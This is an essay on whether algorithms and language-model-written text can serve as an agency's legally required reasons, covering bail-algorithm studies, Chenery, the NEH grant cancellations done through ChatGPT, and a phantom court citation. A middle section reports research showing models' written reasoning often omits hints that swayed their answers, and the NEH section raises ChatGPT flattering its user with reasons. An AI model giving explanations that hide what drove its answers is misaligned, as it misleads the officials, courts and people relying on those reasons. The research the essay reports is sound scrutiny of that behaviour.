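Outside pressure can make officials follow algorithms more often without improving the results. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Strict review by courts could have a similar effect on officials if following the software is easier to defend than departing from it.

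### A randomized trial and why the results differ

Most of these field studies compare cases that may have differed in other ways. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin (*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*). In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. On average, seeing the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterward.

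Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same trial further in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate.

This looks like the opposite of what Kleinberg and colleagues found in New York, but the two studies involved different people and different kinds of tools. The Wisconsin tool was a short points system, while the New York model used machine learning to find more complicated patterns. If one judge in ten can beat an algorithm, a trial in a single county may reveal more about its judge than about algorithms generally. A court cannot use either result to determine how well an unrelated benefits program works.

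*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Human review may therefore add least when an agency has the best argument for using software.

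It is hard for an agency to rely fully on both the argument that an algorithm improves decisions and the argument that it only advises officials, because advice can improve decisions only if it changes some of them. Green notes that Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people objected. He finds a similar contradiction in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted a risk score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it.

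A court asked to defer because a human was involved should find out what that person contributed. The official may have had information that the software lacked, such as from a home visit or a conversation with the claimant, and may have formed a view before seeing the output. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better when they were asked to make a preliminary decision first. An agency could also compare its officials' overrides with what later happened. Without any such evidence, the official's signature adds very little to the reliability of the result, although it may still matter legally.

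### Choices that accuracy data cannot make

Even perfect data would not determine how cautious the fraud detector should be. Suppose the agency makes it more cautious, and it now catches 70 percent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. It then flags 1,400 fraudulent claims and 980 honest ones, so 59 percent of its flags are correct.

The cautious setting wrongly flags 3,920 fewer honest people but misses 400 more frauds. It is the better choice if missing one fraud is less harmful than wrongly flagging about ten honest people (3,920 ÷ 400 = 9.8). That depends on what happens after a flag. A ten-minute check by an official does little harm, but a suspended payment could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

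Accuracy data also cannot settle what counts as a mistake. Some New York judges considered public safety when setting bail, although the statute limited them to flight risk. Posner and Saran note that this could be disobedience or a normal part of how judges adapt laws to real disputes. A model that predicts flight better than those judges is more accurate only if flight is the right thing to predict.

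Green proposes that agencies justify such choices in writing before they adopt an algorithm, include evidence that any human oversight works, and then submit the choices for public review and approval. This would give courts a better basis for deference than an official's signature on one file. The public might still choose badly, particularly if most voters never expect to need the program.

Ruth's care raises the same kind of question. Suppose a study found that 100 tube-fed people with 50 hours of care a week have three emergency hospital admissions a year between them, and that with 56 hours they have two. The extra care takes 600 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours a year, and prevents one admission a year. Even if the study were entirely accurate, it would not establish whether those extra hours are "reasonably necessary".

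## Whether text written by a language model can count as an agency's reasons

An agency official has to judge whether 32 hours of care is "reasonably necessary" for Ruth and give reasons. The reasons matter because a court judges a decision on the grounds the agency relied on. An official can now have a language model write those reasons in seconds. The text may be well organized and cite the right regulation even though no official thought about the case. It may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

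### The rule in Chenery

The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought shares in it during a reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, and said that earlier court decisions about managers' duties required the refusal. Justice Felix Frankfurter found that they did not. The Commission might have had good policy reasons, but it had not relied on them, and a court must judge an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Commission then reached the same result on the basis of its own experience of reorganizations, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

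The managers gained nothing in the end, but the rule kept the choice with the agency to which Congress had given it. If government lawyers could supply a better reason in court, the agency would never have to decide whether it agreed with that reason. English courts take a similar view. In *R v. Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council told a homeless man that it was not satisfied that relatives had harassed his family in Greece. It later told the court that its real reason was that he could reasonably have stayed there anyway. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason.

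*Chenery* excludes reasons invented after the decision. But an official can make up her mind, ask a language model to justify the result, and sign the letter a minute later, so that the invented reasons are already in the record when she issues the decision.

Nobody explained why Ruth needed 24 fewer hours, but a language model could write an explanation, such as that the agency considered her doctor's letter but gave more weight to the standardized assessment. Judges look for statements like that, but this one would be false if nobody had weighed the letter against the assessment.

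### Explanations that leave out the cause

Several experiments have tested whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), followed by a new multiple-choice question. The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong, and they wrote plausible arguments for that answer. The researchers read 426 explanations of biased answers and found only one that mentioned the bias.

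Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, yet Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both models' explanations tended to be longer when they left out the hint, so a judge should not assume that a detailed explanation is candid.

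*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of ordinary questions without hints. The first question was whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, and the second swapped the two. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself, and some models did so repeatedly while giving a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

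The same Claude model did badly on the test with hints and very well on the test with swapped questions. Both results are possible because a model can be consistent and still leave out what influenced it. All these models are now old, and later ones may leave out less, so here too a court would need test results for the model the agency used.

People also explain their choices unreliably. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Unreliable explanations alone therefore do not distinguish a model from an official. They differ because the law gives the decision to the official, who is responsible for the reasons she signs even if she is wrong about her own motives. If a model wrote the reasons, a court first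 has to find out whether any official adopted them.

### Yes or no in 120 characters

A US court had to consider reasons generated by a language model on a large scale after the government canceled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants in April 2025. The grants, worth over $100 million, had gone to scholars, writers and institutions. In May 2026, Judge McMahon held in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations were unlawful.

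President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), to the extent the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities rated its grants for their connection to DEI, and then two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox pasted short grant descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, starting with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

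| Project | Why ChatGPT connected it with DEI |
|---|---|
| An exhibit on the history of whaling | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany | It would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period |
| An edition of surviving Roman laws | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
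| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873 | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but ChatGPT did answer "No" to some descriptions. The wording of the question explains many of its answers, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion. A clerk who had to answer the same question in 20 words might have given some equally poor answers.

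ChatGPT's answers about two projects for veterans show how little its explanations reveal. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, explaining that the series would recognize their contributions. It answered "No" for a reading program for veterans and others in West Texas, explaining that "This initiative focuses on veterans," although the discussion series did too. The veterans' ethnicity presumably explains the different answers, but the descriptions also differed in other ways. A proper test would have been to change only the words "Chinese American" and ask again.

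Fox also instructed ChatGPT to give its answer before its explanation. A language model writes its text in order, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer unless ChatGPT had first reasoned in hidden text. Without such reasoning, the explanation was a justification after the fact, even though it was written before anyone canceled a grant.

### Whose reasons they were

By statute, the chair of the NEH has authority over its grants. Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he agreed that they did not make sense. Before the cancellations, he asked DOGE to spare projects whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI, but he also wrote to Fox that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected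 his recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities, that they had failed to comply with the terms, and that the NEH was redirecting money to further the President's agenda. It did not mention DEI, and nobody had checked whether individual recipients had complied.

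There were at least two sets of reasons, one in the spreadsheets and another in the letters. A court that had only the letters might have accepted the change in priorities as the ground for the decision. The government first produced a record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered another search, it produced about 3,700 more. She wrote that without these additional documents, the court could not tell whether the stated justifications reflected the actual decision. The new evidence changed her view of who had made the decision. In 2025, before the plaintiffs had this evidence, she had found that they had not shown they were likely to succeed in arguing that DOGE acted without authority.

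In court, the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's classifications. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not identify any grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications as part of its official actions, they are its own "for constitutional purposes".

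It seems right to hold an agency responsible for the reasons its software generates, and doing so stops the agency from blaming the software for a discriminatory decision. An agency that sends out a generated letter without reading it should have to answer for its contents, but that does not mean a court should defer to the letter as the agency's considered judgment. In the NEH case, the official with authority over the grants had neither chosen nor understood ChatGPT's reasons, and McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf", but the government was still responsible for those reasons.

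Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that using ChatGPT made the government's motive unusually easy to prove. Courts rarely see an official's exact question next to the answer that led to a decision. Fox would have left much less evidence if he had sorted the grants in his head, although he had also searched their descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay".

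### What the judgment did not decide

The court ruled against the government on three grounds. The government violated the First Amendment by canceling grants because of the views it associated with them and their connection with the Biden administration. It violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose grants. And DOGE had no legal authority to make the decisions. None of these grounds depends on the use of AI, so the government would probably still have lost if Fox had written every explanation himself.

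McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary and capricious. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court had cast doubt on whether district courts can hear such Administrative Procedure Act claims about canceled grants. Some of the plaintiffs accepted that the orders appeared to block their claim but preserved it for appeal. McMahon could grant the same relief on the other grounds, so she left the claim undecided until the Supreme Court rules more fully. The case is therefore not a precedent for the view that generated reasons fail the *State Farm* test, though it contains plenty of evidence for that view.

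The judge ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but not to pay the grants immediately. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) mentions an appeal by the plaintiffs to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, with argument due on 29 May 2026. That appeal concerns closed NEH offices and programs, not ChatGPT. The government had 60 days to file its own appeal against the May judgment. The judgment is a district court ruling, so it does not bind judges in other cases.

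### A quotation from no known case

In November 2026 a Canadian court dealt with defective reasons without finding out where they came from. Canada's refugee tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status in 2024 after the government learned that he had been convicted in Hungary of harassing his former partner. He said he had not known of the case and that the police force he once worked for had invented the charges. The result depended partly on whether harassment counts as a "serious" crime under the Refugee Convention. The tribunal member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it does.

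In *Horvath v. Canada*, an adjudicator removed refugee status relying on a quotation that does not exist in the Federal Court's decisions. Justice Angus Grant called its source a "phantom" decision and sent the case back, partly for this reason. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that Grant would have overlooked a missing citation to a real case, or an accurate paraphrase of settled law, but this quotation appeared to answer the central question in the case.

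The court did not attribute the invented quotation to AI, though language models are known to invent quotations. Grant found it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. The man's lawyer told Mach that nobody had raised AI in the case, and that he thought the member had carelessly misread the case law. The tribunal says it directs its members not to use AI in their decisions.

Grant did not need to know the cause, because the quotation would have been just as false if a tired member had made it up. This approach is sensible for errors that a judge can check, and it avoids a dispute about who wrote the text. It works less well for statements about a person's thinking, because a judge can look up a quotation but has no similar way to check whether an official weighed the letter from Ruth's doctor.

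### Rules written with AI

US agencies are also using language models to make general rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the department's general counsel had told staff he wanted "good enough" rules. Ascher writes that DOGE and other agencies have tried to use language models to remove large numbers of regulations with very little human oversight.

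Other agencies use AI to analyze public comments on proposed rules. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI to sort comments by subject and sentiment. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. The law requires reasoned decision-making, and people generally cannot tell how current AI systems reach their conclusions.

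The risk depends on what the agency does with the output. Counting supporters and opponents has little legal importance, because a rulemaking is not a vote. But an agency must respond to significant comments, and one comment can be enough to defeat a rule. Suppose an agency receives 50,000 comments on a rule like the one in *Chemical Manufacturers*, and one of them points out that the pollutant is a solid at ordinary temperatures. A sentiment tool could label 98 percent of the comments correctly, including that one as "neutral", without anyone at the agency having read it.

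A model that drafts the agency's replies can also generate reasons for rejecting every comment, including those that no official has considered. The agency would then appear to have dealt with an objection that might have changed its mind. A challenger could still win, as before language models, if the reply was wrong or missed the point, but a good reply would probably survive even if nobody at the agency had thought about it.

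### The clerk's draft

A strong argument for AI drafting is that responsible officials have never written most of what they sign. Law clerks draft judges' opinions, and agency staff write rules of several hundred pages that the agency head approves after a briefing. *Morgan* allowed assistants to sift and summarize the evidence. On this view, if an official checks a draft, agrees with it and takes responsibility for it, the reasons become the official's own, whether a clerk or a computer wrote the first version.

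Courts have even accepted text written by one of the parties. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), the US Supreme Court criticized judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that such findings are still the court's own. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a judgment in which 321 of the 368 paragraphs came almost verbatim from the plaintiffs' arguments. It held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge had not considered the issues independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments, which suggested that the judge had considered the issues independently.

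If judges may adopt a draft written by a party that wants to win, it is hard to see why an official may not adopt one written by a model. Banning generated text would also hurt claimants, because a model could help a tired official write Ruth a clear letter that she and her doctor can answer, when the official might otherwise send her a standard phrase.

The comparison is weaker when officials have little time to check. Ruth's official has about 40 files to finish in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes for each. Reading a 1,500-word draft takes about six minutes, which leaves her six to compare it with the file. A human assistant could not write 40 such drafts a day, and that used to limit how many reasoned decisions an official could sign. Fox's spreadsheet contained about 1,160 descriptions. At ten minutes each, a person would have needed more than 190 hours to write the explanations, and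 might have noticed errors such as linking whaling to DEI.

An assistant who has read the file can also warn the official that the evidence is thin or that the conclusion seems wrong. A model can do this too if asked, but Fox asked only for a yes or no and a brief explanation. Ascher would let agencies use language models only where accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. If checking an output is not feasible, the model may be unsuitable for the task.

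### Evidence that an official adopted the text

A signature is poor evidence that an official adopted a draft, as McDonald's typed name shows. A sworn statement that the official "carefully reviewed" the draft is not much better if the agency attaches the same statement to every decision. American law usually forbids questioning officials about their thoughts, but software can record what people do with it, and courts could ask for those records.

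The most useful items would be the instructions given to the model, the version of the model, the text it produced and the text the official signed. The instructions would show whether the official supplied the reasons, as in "Explain that I refused this claim because the applicant's income was above the limit", or asked the model to find some, as in "Write reasons for refusing this claim". A court could also ask which documents the official opened and how often she had rejected or substantially changed the model's drafts in other cases.

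Evidence of whether an official reviewed a draft can mislead. She may change a few words to make it look as if she has reviewed it, or leave a good draft alone because she agrees with it. A draft may also stay open on her screen for a long time while she is away. The evidence is more convincing when several pieces support the same conclusion, as in the NEH case, where officials had not read the applications, had copied the explanations word for word and could not name one they had rejected.

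Agencies will object to disclosing their prompts because drafts and internal advice are normally confidential, so that staff can speak frankly. This is a fair reason to protect an official's request to shorten a paragraph, but a poor one to hide an instruction that determines who gets a benefit or keeps a grant, because such an instruction works as a rule. In the NEH case, the test that ChatGPT applied to each grant appeared only in Fox's question to it.

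Not every decision needs this much evidence. If a letter refuses a benefit because the claimant earned $2,100 and the limit is $2,000, a court can check both figures, and it hardly matters who wrote the letter. If the statute calls for judgment, the court has more reason to ask whether anybody exercised it. The presumption of regularity suggests that the court could presume an official adopted the reasons she signed until the claimant points to some evidence that she did not. An invented quotation, a reason that contradicts the file, or identical wording in unrelated cases should be enough. The agency would then have to produce its records.

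Suppose Ruth's letter said that the agency had weighed her doctor's evidence, but the records showed that the official had never opened the doctor's letter and had asked the model only to "justify 32 hours". Under *Chenery*, the court could not uphold the decision just because somebody might reasonably have preferred the assessment. It would send the case back for an official to read the doctor's letter and decide. That official might still choose 32 hours, but would have to explain why.
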